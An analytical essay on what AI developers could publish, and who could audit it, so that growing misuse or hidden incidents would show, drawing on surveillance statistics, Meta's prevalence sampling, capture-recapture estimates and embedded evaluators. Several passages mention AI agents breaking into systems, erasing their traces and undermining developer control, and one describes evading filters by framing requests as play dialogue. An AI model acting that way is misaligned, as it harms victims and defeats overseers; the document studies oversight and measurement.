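Published statistics have a poor record at uncovering secret surveillance. Leaks, courts and internal reviews have exposed most of the major problems:

| Problem | How the public learned of it | Published figures at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping without warrants after 2001 | New York Times, December 2005 | FISA totals, which excluded it |
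| Bulk collection of phone records | USA Today, May 2006; leaked court order, June 2013 | Number of applications |
| Breaches of the rules on searching those records, 2006–2009 | Documents that the government declassified in 2013 | None on breaches |
| Undercount of national security letters | Inspector General, 2007 | Classified totals |
| Irregular call records | NSA announcement, June 2018 | Targets and records |
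| Unrecorded FBI searches | Court opinion and Inspector General, 2025 | A total that omitted them |
| Unreliable count of wiretaps | Gidari's comparison, 2015 | Two totals that disagreed |

Only the last problem became known mainly through published figures. The surveillance court, which had access that outsiders lacked, dealt with the breaches of 2006–2009 in secret. For about six months in 2009, it stopped the NSA from searching the phone records freely. The public did not see the documents until four years later.

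The table is a little unfair to statistics, because few worth comparing existed for much of this period. Most phone companies began publishing totals only after the 2013 leak, so Gidari could not have made his comparison much earlier. A leak also requires someone to take a serious personal risk, which a yearly report does not. But better statistics would probably not have exposed the warrantless wiretapping, since a government that hides a programme from the courts is unlikely to include it in a published total. Figures have been more useful for showing that an official count is wrong than for revealing unsuspected activities.

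### What made the discoveries possible

Publishing figures for an activity in two units helps when one figure can rise without the other. Readers who saw only the number of orders would have thought the call-records programme was small and stable. One organisation can publish both figures from its own records, so this is usually the easiest improvement to make. However, readers can still be left with a strange ratio between the two figures that only a specialist can interpret.

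A second count is most useful when other people keep it for their own reasons. A phone company has to know about a wiretap to switch it on, even if the prosecutor never files a report. In one case that Gidari describes, a state prosecutor used a judge's forged signature to wiretap her boyfriend, a detective, for about a year. Presumably the phone company counted that order and the courts didn't. One extra order would be hard to notice in the totals, but anyone who matched the two lists order by order would find it.

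Matching could also settle Gidari's larger question. Suppose an auditor picked 100 wiretap entries at random from the phone companies' records and looked for the orders behind them in the courts' list. If the auditor found 95, the gap would exist mostly because the companies and the courts count in different units. If only 35 turned up, most of the orders behind the companies' figures would be missing from the official count.

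A stable series lets readers repeat a comparison and notice when something changes. For that, the figures have to be equally complete each year, as well as defined the same way. News reports in 2009 announced that wiretaps had fallen 14 percent the year before, to 1,891, but prosecutors were still filing late reports. According to IVN, these later raised the total to 2,632 and reduced the fall to 10 percent. The Drug Enforcement Administration cleared its backlog in 2024, which raised that year's figure and made the drop in 2025 look larger than it was. Readers therefore need to know how complete each year's figures are, as well as what they count.

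Event-level records let outsiders ask questions that the publisher didn't think of. For example, readers can count late reports or crashes involving cyclists in NHTSA's data even if the agency never planned to publish those totals. The date and place of an event are especially valuable because they let a reader find the same event in another source. They can also identify the people involved, so a publisher may have to make them less precise. Like totals, event-level records miss events that nobody wrote down, as with the FBI's exigent letters.

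## What should an AI developer publish so that a problem would show?

AI developers could make growing misuse easier to notice by adding six things to their reports: a second counting unit, a denominator, an estimate from a random sample, recalculated older figures, a list of what they don't monitor, and records of individual events. Each addition has weaknesses, and some harms are too rare to appear in any sample.

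### Units and denominators

If a developer reported the number of people behind its banned accounts as well as the number of accounts, readers could tell whether a jump in bans came from more abusers or from the same ones opening more accounts. But the company, like ODNI with its surveillance targets, would have to guess which accounts belong to the same person.

The choice of denominator can make the same mistakes look rare or common. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the content users produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. It also publishes its *precision*, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of the content it acted on that broke the rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of about 91 percent on Facebook at the end of June 2026, so roughly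 one action in 11 was a mistake. Both figures can be right, because users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter. The first is useful to someone deciding whether to post a photo, but someone whose photo has just been removed would want to know the precision.

A rate can also fall because harmless use grows. If ten million students start using a chatbot for homework and the number of fraudsters stays the same, the fraud rate drops, but just as many people are defrauded. A developer should therefore publish the number of harmful uses and the total number of uses as well as the rate.

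### How Meta estimates prevalence

Enforcement counts leave out whatever the company missed. Of the hate speech that Meta was removing from Facebook in 2021, its software found over 97 percent before any user reported it, up from 23.6 percent when Meta began publishing the figure. But Meta acknowledged in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that this rate doesn't show what the company is missing. If software finds 970 posts, users report 30 and another 50,000 stay up unnoticed, the rate is 97 percent, and it would rise to 100 percent if users stopped reporting.

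For this reason, Meta treats prevalence as its most important measure. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares the method to sampling air to estimate how polluted it is. Meta draws a random sample of *views*, the times a piece of content appears on somebody's screen, so a post that a million people see is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post that one person sees. Reviewers decide whether each sampled item breaks the rules, and the share that does is the estimate. Meta publishes the result as a range to allow for sampling error.

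For the last quarter of 2021, Meta reported that it had acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook, and estimated that 2 to 3 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. If its software had begun to miss more hate speech, the number of actions would probably have fallen, which could have looked like progress, but the estimated share of views would have risen.

The estimate depends on the reviewers' labels. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), the accountants Ernst & Young concluded that Meta had calculated these figures fairly by its own criteria. They gave no opinion on whether reviewers had labelled content correctly, and they warned that different acceptable methods could give materially different results. The sample also excludes private messages, which matters for AI developers because nearly all chatbot conversations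 are private.

Several U.S. states object that low prevalence figures mislead the public. According to Social Media Today, 33 states filed a complaint contrasting Meta's figure of 10 or 11 hate-speech views per 10,000 with an internal survey in which 19.3 percent of Instagram users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. Tennessee alleges in a separate complaint that Meta publishes its reports to create a "façade" of safety.

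Much of the gap in the 33 states' comparison could arise because one figure counts views and the other counts users. If one view in 1,000 is of hate speech, a user who sees 200 posts has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing at least one such post. Users may also define hate speech more broadly than Meta does. But the states have a point, because a parent is more likely to care about the share of teenagers who see something harmful than about the share of views that are harmful, and Meta could publish both.

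### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

AI developers have begun to publish estimates of this kind. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that, among people who use ChatGPT in a given week, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For every 100 million weekly users, that would be 150,000 and 70,000 people, with some overlap between the two groups.

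OpenAI also published the share of messages that show these signs. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01 percent of messages, a seventh of the rate for users, since one such message in a week is enough to count a user. Readers can't compare the two rates for suicide, because the message rate of 0.05 percent includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, while the user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

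These estimates measure how many users are in distress, not how often ChatGPT makes things worse. OpenAI reports that a new version of its model reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by about 65 percent, but it doesn't give the share of real responses that were unsatisfactory before or after. A 65 percent reduction could be a fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, and the first would leave ten times as many people with a bad answer.

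OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly change estimates of something so rare. Its system flags conversations that may show distress, and it makes two kinds of error:

true share = share flagged × precision ÷ recall

*Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that show the sign, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the system flags. Suppose the system flags 0.15 percent of users. If precision is 90 percent and recall is 30 percent, the true share is 0.45 percent. If precision is 30 percent and recall is 90 percent, the true share is 0.05 percent, one-ninth as much. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, but it publishes neither precision nor recall and doesn't say whether it has already corrected the 0.15 percent for these errors.

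Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had not described its method in detail or explained why it left out problems such as substance abuse. OpenAI also did not commit to updating the figures regularly, and it warned that later figures might not be comparable. Platformer welcomed the research but hoped for new data within a year to show whether the harms had become less common. OpenAI's single estimate showed that a very large number of people talk to ChatGPT about suicide, but readers would need repeated estimates to see whether the problem is getting worse.

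### What a sample can find

The limit of about 3 ÷ *n* on what clean test runs can prove also applies to random samples. If a developer reviews a random sample of 10,000 conversations and finds no cases of a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. In 100 million conversations, that would be 30,000 cases.

Noticing a change in the rate takes a larger sample than finding a single case. The last column of this table gives the sample size a developer would need in each half-year for about an 80 percent chance of noticing that the rate had doubled.

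| Rate of harm | Cases per 100 million conversations | Sample for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Sample to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 30 million | 240 million |

People could review the samples in the top row. The middle row would require software to do most of the reviewing, which brings back the problem of precision and recall. The bottom row is not feasible because it would require reliably judging 240 million conversations, and a developer that could do that would hardly need a sample.

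Meta gets more from its samples by drawing more views from places where violations are likely, a method called *stratified sampling*. This would help an AI developer measure the misuse its software flags much more than the misuse it misses. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves serious misuse, and the software flags 1 percent of conversations, which include 90 percent of the misuse. Reviewers who read 5,000 flagged conversations should find about 45 cases, enough for a decent estimate. If they also read 5,000 unflagged conversations, they will probably find no misuse, but that result would still be consistent with a rate of 6 in 10,000 among them, six times the true rate for all conversations.

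For terrorist propaganda on Facebook in late 2021, Meta could say only that prevalence was at most 0.05 percent. With simple random sampling, finding no cases in 6,000 views would give the same upper bound. Meta published no prevalence figure for child sexual exploitation, although it had acted on 19.8 million pieces of such content.

Sampling therefore suits harms that happen thousands of times a week, such as wrong medical answers, help with ordinary fraud or unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. It is no use for finding the one user in 50 million who gets real help with a biological weapon. Meta's method assumes that harm is proportional to the number of views, which is plausible for nudity but clearly wrong for weapons. Sampling would also miss a hacker who splits an attack into 50 requests from different accounts, because each conversation would look innocent. A developer has to search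 for these dangers deliberately, and readers need to know how well it searches.

### Changed rules and unmonitored use

Meta's estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta said the prevalence only "appeared to increase" because it had changed reviewers' training and procedures. But readers can't tell how much of the rise was real, because Meta doesn't adjust its earlier estimates for such changes.

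A later fall in the reported prevalence of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, raises a similar question. Meta credits the fall to language models that helped it catch more violations. But Meta had also announced in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports, so some of the fall could come from the new way of measuring.

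Changes in what a company allows can have an even larger effect. Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission* reports that Meta lifted some of its restrictions on posts about immigration and gender in January 2025. Posts it now permits no longer count as violations, so its prevalence figures could stay level while users see more of the posts it used to remove.

A developer can deal with all three cases by keeping a sample from the previous half-year and relabelling it under the new rules. If it has to delete old conversations for privacy reasons, it can label one current sample under both sets of rules. This roughly doubles the reviewers' work for one period. It would be much better than an unexplained jump, though imperfect, because reviewers with new training can't easily go back to judging as they did before.

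A list of what the developer doesn't monitor would also keep readers from assuming that its ban totals cover all use. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for about 133 million contractor exchanges, and readers could not have known this from its ban totals. Such a list can include only the gaps that the company has noticed, and it could also show abusers which products are unmonitored. A developer could reduce that risk by immediately publishing the share of use that it doesn't monitor and naming the product once it has closed the gap.

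### Records of single events

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration publishes a database of reports of harm that medicines may have caused patients. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, while manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) write in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* that the database contained more than 27 million reports by September 2023. They expected AI to need something similar as specific harms became known.

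For each confirmed case of serious misuse, an AI developer's report could give the date it happened, the date the company discovered it, the product, the type of misuse, how the company found it and whether the user succeeded. Readers could then spot slow detection, or a cluster of cases after the launch of a new feature. Delaying publication by six months would give the company time to fix the weakness and the police time to finish urgent work. If the company numbered cases as it opened them, readers could tell from a missing number that it had left one out.

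Bommasani and colleagues warn that readers can easily misinterpret the drug reports without proper statistics. A widely used medicine gets more reports than a rarely used one even if it is safer, and a news story can prompt people to report side effects they would otherwise have ignored. An increase in a developer's records could also have harmless causes, so the records are most useful alongside an estimate of how common the problem is.

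### Six design principles

Bommasani and colleagues derived six principles for AI developers' reports from the successes and failures of social media companies' reports. The last column of the table compares these principles with what developers now publish about the use of their *foundation models*, which are large models with many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

| Principle | What it asks for | Social media reports, early 2024 | AI developers' reports on use |
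|---|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | All the information in one place | Yes | Partly |
| Structure | Predictable sections on set questions | Yes | Partly |
| Contextualisation | Explanations of terms such as "user" | In the best reports | Rarely; Anthropic doesn't define an account |
| Independent specification | Outsiders decide what to include | Generally no | Only where the law requires it |
| Standardisation | The same figures in the same form | Generally no | Only in the EU templates |
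| Methodology | An explanation of each calculation | Often no | Partly; OpenAI explains how it counts child-safety reports |

Having someone outside the company decide which figures it publishes matters most for revealing problems, because a company that chooses its own can leave out the bad ones. X, for example, would have had little reason to volunteer how many moderators it had for each language. When the EU's Digital Services Act first made social media companies report this, X had over 2,000 moderators for English but at most two whose main language was Dutch, and the same was true of Polish and several other languages.

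Developers came closest to adopting the proposal in 2024, when 14 of them answered the same 100 questions for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). On average, each disclosed new information on almost 17 points. The questions ranged from training data to terms of service, and the answers did not amount to a regular report on misuse. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues added questions about how often companies enforce their usage policies and whether they disclose incidents of misuse. They found that the use and effects of models were still among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

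### The same year in two reports

Imagine a developer whose users hold 1.1 billion conversations in each half of a year. Its filters cover one billion of them. In the first half, users succeed in misusing the model in 250,000 of the covered conversations, which means that they get real help with something the rules forbid. In the second half, they succeed in 500,000. The developer could publish this report, in which every figure is accurate:

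| Reassuring version | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Attempts at misuse blocked | 2.0 million | 2.4 million |
| Bans that began with the company's own detection | 97% | 98% |
| Case reports published | 6 | 8 |

The company would appear to be blocking 20 percent more misuse and relying less on complaints. A developer with steady or falling misuse and slightly stricter filters could publish the same table. R in the detection test is therefore close to 1 for a reader who fears that successful misuse has doubled.

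The developer could instead publish this:

| Revealing version | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Conversations covered by filters and sampling | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Attempts at misuse blocked | 2.0 million | 2.4 million |
| Conversations in the random sample | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Successful misuse found in the sample | 20 | 40 |
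| Fraud among those cases | 12 | 31 |
| Planted cases that the sample's reviewers recognised | 80% | 80% |
| Planted attempts that the filters blocked | 890 of 1,000 | 830 of 1,000 |
| Counting rules | | Unchanged |

The reviewers found 20 cases in the first sample, but they recognise only 80 percent of misuse, so there were probably about 25. That scales up to 250,000 cases in a billion conversations. The same calculation gives 500,000 for the second half. Because of sampling error, the first number could be anywhere from about 150,000 to 390,000 and the second from about 360,000 to 680,000.

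Finding 20 cases and then 40 is about 30 times as likely if the rate doubled as if it stayed the same, so R is about 30. A reader who had put the chance of a doubling at 20 percent should now put it at about 88 percent. If the reviewers had found 20 cases both times, R would have been about 0.1, and that estimate should have fallen to about 2 percent.

The table also suggests that misuse doubled because users tried more often and the filters weakened. Total attempts, blocked and successful, rose 29 percent, from about 2.25 million in the first half to 2.9 million in the second, and the share that got through rose from 11 percent to 17 percent. The planted attempts show the same weakening, which makes it less likely that the sample was a fluke. Fraud accounts for 19 of the 20 additional cases. If the developer later published event-level records showing that most of the fraud involved one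 feature launched in August, a journalist would know to ask about that feature.

The revealing version doesn't show what happened in the 100 million conversations that the company didn't monitor. A sample of this size also couldn't rule out a few cases of help with biological weapons.

### Would companies game the figures?

Companies may improve a published figure without improving what it is supposed to measure. For example, Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes internal Meta documents about the company's public library of the advertisements on its platforms. According to the documents, Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads, then repeatedly ran those searches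 and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

Meta's staff called this managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. In the final week they found fewer than 100 such ads, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator remarked that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Japan did not introduce the advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared, and Meta added the tactic to a plan for other countries. Some of the ads it deleted were real scams, so users benefited a little.

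Meta could do this because it knew which searches the regulators would run. A random sample of all ads, drawn after the period had ended, would have been much harder to manipulate, because Meta could have improved the result only by removing scams everywhere. The same is true of a random sample of chatbot conversations. The Meta case is therefore a good argument against figures that a company can predict and target, but a weak one against publishing figures at all.

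A company that samples at random can still cheat in other ways. It can narrow its definition of misuse, tell reviewers not to count borderline cases, or leave its worst product out of the sample. It can also train its filters on the planted cases or plant easy ones. Fixed rules and a list of unmonitored products make some of these tricks visible. Publishing several figures also helps, because reviewers who are told to be lenient will find less misuse in the sample but also miss more of the planted cases. A company could still falsify everything it publishes, and only someone with access to its records could catch it.

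### Would the most diligent company look worst?

Amazon looked bad because it searched its training data and reported what it found, whereas a company that searches less can look better, as Meta's recent figures show. After changes in January 2025, Meta relied more on users to report hateful posts. An Australian royal commission heard that Facebook removed about 5.8 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. A reader who took removals as a measure of hate speech would think it had fallen by 79 percent. Meta's witness told the commission that antisemitic content had not increased, but he didn't claim that it had fallen by nearly that much.

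For AI developers, publishing coverage and detection rates would change the comparison. *Planted test cases* are examples of misuse that a company, or preferably an outsider, slips into the system to see whether the monitoring catches them. A reader can then estimate the total:

estimated cases = confirmed cases ÷ (share of use monitored × share of planted cases caught)

Here are two invented developers of the same size:

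| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases of misuse | 720 | 150 |
| Share of use monitored | 90% | 50% |
| Share of planted cases caught | 80% | 20% |
| Estimated cases of misuse | 1,000 | 1,500 |

A reader can see from all three rows that A probably has a third less misuse than B and catches most of it, while B misses nine cases in ten. From the confirmed cases alone, A would look almost five times as bad as B.

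The estimate assumes that misuse is equally common in the unmonitored part, though abusers may well prefer that part. It also assumes that planted cases are as hard to catch as real ones. If B's monitoring caught only 10 percent of real misuse, B would have about 3,000 cases. The estimate is less precise when few cases are planted. If B caught 4 of 20 planted cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent, and its estimated number of cases from about 700 to over 5,000. If it caught 200 of 1,000, the range of estimated cases would narrow to roughly 1,300 to 1,700.

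Outsiders have run a rougher version of this test with real content. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 accounts and eight posts, 7.5 percent of the total, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). The ADL may want more removed than Instagram's rules require, so this doesn't prove that Instagram failed to enforce its rules on the rest. A test with planted cases avoids that dispute if both sides agree beforehand on which cases break the rules.

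A diligent developer could still suffer if it published all this and its rivals published nothing, because journalists would probably quote the 720 and leave out the rest. The comparison protects A only if B has to publish the same rows.

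## Who could check the figures, and what may stay confidential?

The comparison between the two invented developers is worthless if either keeps bad records or lies about them. Developers compile their transparency reports from their own logs, whatever the format. Outsiders can check those logs against a separate count of the same events or get permission to inspect the logs themselves.

### Who else sees the same events

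Other organisations already hold records that overlap with a developer's. NCMEC knows how many child-safety reports each company has sent, so it could easily catch a company that published a false total. Amazon could count the matches it finds on its Bedrock service for each developer's models. Neither record would help much in checking figures on fraud or hacking.

Victims can notice what a developer misses, as Hugging Face did in July. Their logs also make a break-in harder to hide, because an agent has to alter both the victim's logs and the developer's. But victims see only what reaches them, so none could have counted how many times agents took over OpenAI's internal service.

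Outside testers usually start work late in a model's development. Apollo Research tests AI models for signs that they are working against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Government bodies can also count incidents, but they may count them differently. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Three months earlier, the state's Office of Emergency Services had said that the same break-in didn't meet the threshold for a report. One state government could therefore publish counts of both 80 and zero for the same company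 and year. Readers would need a list of the 80 incidents to compare that count with anything OpenAI publishes.

### Estimating what both counts missed

Comparing two incomplete lists of events can show roughly how many events are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They tag and release one catch, then see how many fish in the next catch have tags.

Suppose a developer logs 80 incidents in a year (an invented number, unrelated to the attorney general's). An outside body logs 50 incidents involving the same developer, and 20 incidents appear on both lists. The developer therefore caught 20 of the outsider's 50, or 40 percent. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 80 are 40 percent of the total:

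estimated total = developer's count × outsider's count ÷ incidents on both lists

80 × 50 ÷ 20 = 200

The two lists together contain 110 different incidents, so about 90 are on neither. Because only 20 incidents are on both lists, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 150 to 280.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. If both sides tend to miss the same incidents, this assumption fails and the estimate is too low. For example, if there were another 300 incidents in which agents erased their traces so well that neither side could notice, both lists would stay the same. The formula would still give 200, but the true total would be 500.

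Copying has a similar effect. If the outside body adds 20 incidents it learned of from the developer's announcements, its list grows to 70, the overlap grows to 40, and the estimate falls to 140.

The estimate can also be too high. If the developer mainly notices what happens on its own servers and the outsider mainly hears from victims, the lists will share few incidents even if each includes nearly all incidents of its kind. With an overlap of five, the formula would give 800. For serious incidents, the estimate seems more likely to be too low, because dramatic break-ins tend to end up on every list and quiet ones on none. A reader should therefore usually treat the result as a minimum.

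For any of this to work, somebody has to match the incidents one by one, because the overlap can't be worked out from totals alone. If the developer published only "80" and the outsider only "50", the overlap could be anything from zero to 50, and the estimate anything from 80 upwards.

### Three kinds of audit

An auditor can check a total against the database, check the database against the underlying evidence, or look for activity that never entered the database. Each takes more work and more access than the one before, and companies can describe all of them as an independent audit. The FBI's incomplete search total for 2024 shows how much the results can differ:

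| What the auditor checks | Method | Likely result for the FBI's total |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Recalculate the total from the database | The total is correct |
| Records | Compare a sample of entries with the evidence behind them | Agents labelled a few searches wrongly |
| Unrecorded activity | Watch people work, test the software and examine other logs | A search filter leaves no record |

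In the 2007 audit of national security letters, the auditors started from case files instead of only checking the arithmetic, so they found letters that were missing from the FBI's database.

The outside assessment of Meta's enforcement figures was mostly of the first kind. Meta promised it in August 2020, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young signed its opinion in May 2022. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, Sarang, a Meta manager, writes that the company gave the firm full access to the data and documents it needed and to dozens of employees. The accountants recalculated figures, inspected evidence and examined Meta's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep the figures accurate.

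This is a serious check, because a company that invented its figures would have had to deceive accountants who could question its engineers. But Ernst & Young declined to judge whether reviewers had labelled content correctly, and it also gave no opinion on Meta's description of its methods. In that description, Meta says that at least two people review every item in the prevalence sample, and that the sample left out some languages and some parts of the platforms.

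An accurate figure can also remain unexplained. In the last quarter of 2021, Meta restored 180,500 pieces of content on Facebook that it had acted on as child sexual exploitation, although users had appealed only about 800 such decisions. Most of the restorations apparently did not result from that quarter's appeals. An accountant could confirm both numbers without finding out whether, for example, Meta had discovered that its software was removing harmless family photos or had reversed one large batch of mistakes.

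An AI developer could easily recount 11.4 million banned accounts. An auditor could draw 500 of the bans at random and check the records to find out how many were temporary suspensions, how many involved the same people and why the company imposed them. Neither check would have revealed the contractor exchanges that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters didn't cover, because there were no bans to examine. To find that gap, an auditor would need a list of every place where the company's models run and would have to ask which filters cover each one.

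### Audit laws and pledges

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in AI safety every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

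Law firms disagree about what the audit covers. Skadden describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law and limits the audit to the section on *frontier AI frameworks*, the published plans in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The quoted text makes this narrower reading more likely. If it is right, the auditor will check whether a developer follows its plan, but need not check whether the developer reported every critical safety incident, except where the plan covers incidents. On either reading, the auditor has no obvious reason to check voluntary figures such as Anthropic's ban totals.

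A California bill, AB 1405, would create a public register of AI auditors. The register could help readers find out who an auditor is, but it wouldn't give the auditor anything to audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires independent audits under its frontier AI law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed in September 2026, is voluntary. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could satisfy that wording with either an accountant who recalculates totals or a team that searches its training data.

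Anthropic has gone furthest in allowing outside checks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

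However, customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. Excluding customer data makes sense for privacy, but it means METR probably can't check what users did before Anthropic banned them. So even the evaluators with the most access may be unable to verify the figures in Anthropic's transparency reports. They could still test Anthropic's monitoring with planted cases, without reading anyone's conversations.

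Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. If no review appears, readers won't know whether SecureBio is still working on it or has written something Anthropic didn't like.

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's control and whether anyone would notice. METR's part is closest to a search for unrecorded activity. OpenAI plans to let METR sample from the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by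 trial and reward) and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.

| Check | Subject | Who chooses the checker | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the developer's risk framework | Developer, under independence rules | Begins in 2028 |
| White House accord | Not fixed in detail | Developer | Signed in September; voluntary |
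| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, without customer data | Anthropic | Access began by 15 October |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Attempts by models to undermine control | OpenAI | Announced; no start date given |

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

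Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four assessors good choices but argues that these conditions fall short of the pledge to match Anthropic that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September.

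The rule on interviews could matter a great deal, because unrecorded activity doesn't appear in the files and an employee who mentions it in private may be the only way to find it. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator where to look.

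In every row of the table, the company chooses its own checker. That doesn't make the result worthless, since companies also choose their financial auditors, but an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm wrote before the governor signed the bill, explains that the auditor's payment can't depend on the result and that the auditor can't have any other financial interest in the developer.

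A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, might struggle to meet that standard. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will also pay for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

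### What detail could help attackers

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, but how they should handle each detail depends on the reason. Suppose a developer discovers that fraudsters get past its filters by writing their requests as dialogue for a play. If it published this method at once, others would copy it. The developer could publish the number of cases immediately and the method six months later, once it has fixed the filters.

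The delay does little harm if the company understands the problem and is already working on it, but it does more if the company has overlooked a pattern that outsiders would have spotted. For example, if 100 people a month lose money to a fraud that a journalist would have recognised from the case records, a six-month delay adds 600 victims.

A delay also needs an end date, or it becomes a way to withhold information permanently. Even a legal deadline may not be enough, since the government missed the one for the surveillance court's opinion on search filters.

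Some details, such as instructions for making a pathogen, never become safe to publish. The only reasonable way to check these is to have an expert read the full version and publish a conclusion. The expert should not need the company's permission to publish.

### Users' privacy

Records of single events can identify people even without names. "A user in Galway asked for help with a stalking campaign on 3 May" might be enough for the victim, the police or a neighbour to work out who the user was. A developer can protect users by giving less detail, such as only the month and the country.

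Coarser records are harder to match with a second source. If the developer's 80 incidents in the earlier example were spread evenly over the year, there would be about 0.2 a day, or almost seven a month. Someone who knows the exact date of an incident will usually find at most one candidate in the developer's list, but someone who knows only the month will have to choose among several and will sometimes match the wrong pair. If ten false matches raise the overlap from 20 to 30, the estimated total falls from 200 to 133, and the developer appears to have missed far fewer incidents than it did.

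A trusted third party could compare the exact records in private and publish only the size of the overlap. Nobody would have to publish the date of anyone's conversation, but readers would have to trust the third party's matching.

Companies sometimes also suppress small numbers, for instance by printing "fewer than 10". Like a reporting band, this protects the few people concerned but hides the first cases of a new kind of misuse. Companies could usually protect users just as well by publishing the exact worldwide number and suppressing only the numbers for each country.

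### Trade secrets

When the evidence is commercially valuable, the usual remedy is to let a cleared reader see the full version and publish conclusions. METR published two such reports on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Together they show what a cleared reader can find out and what the public still can't check.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

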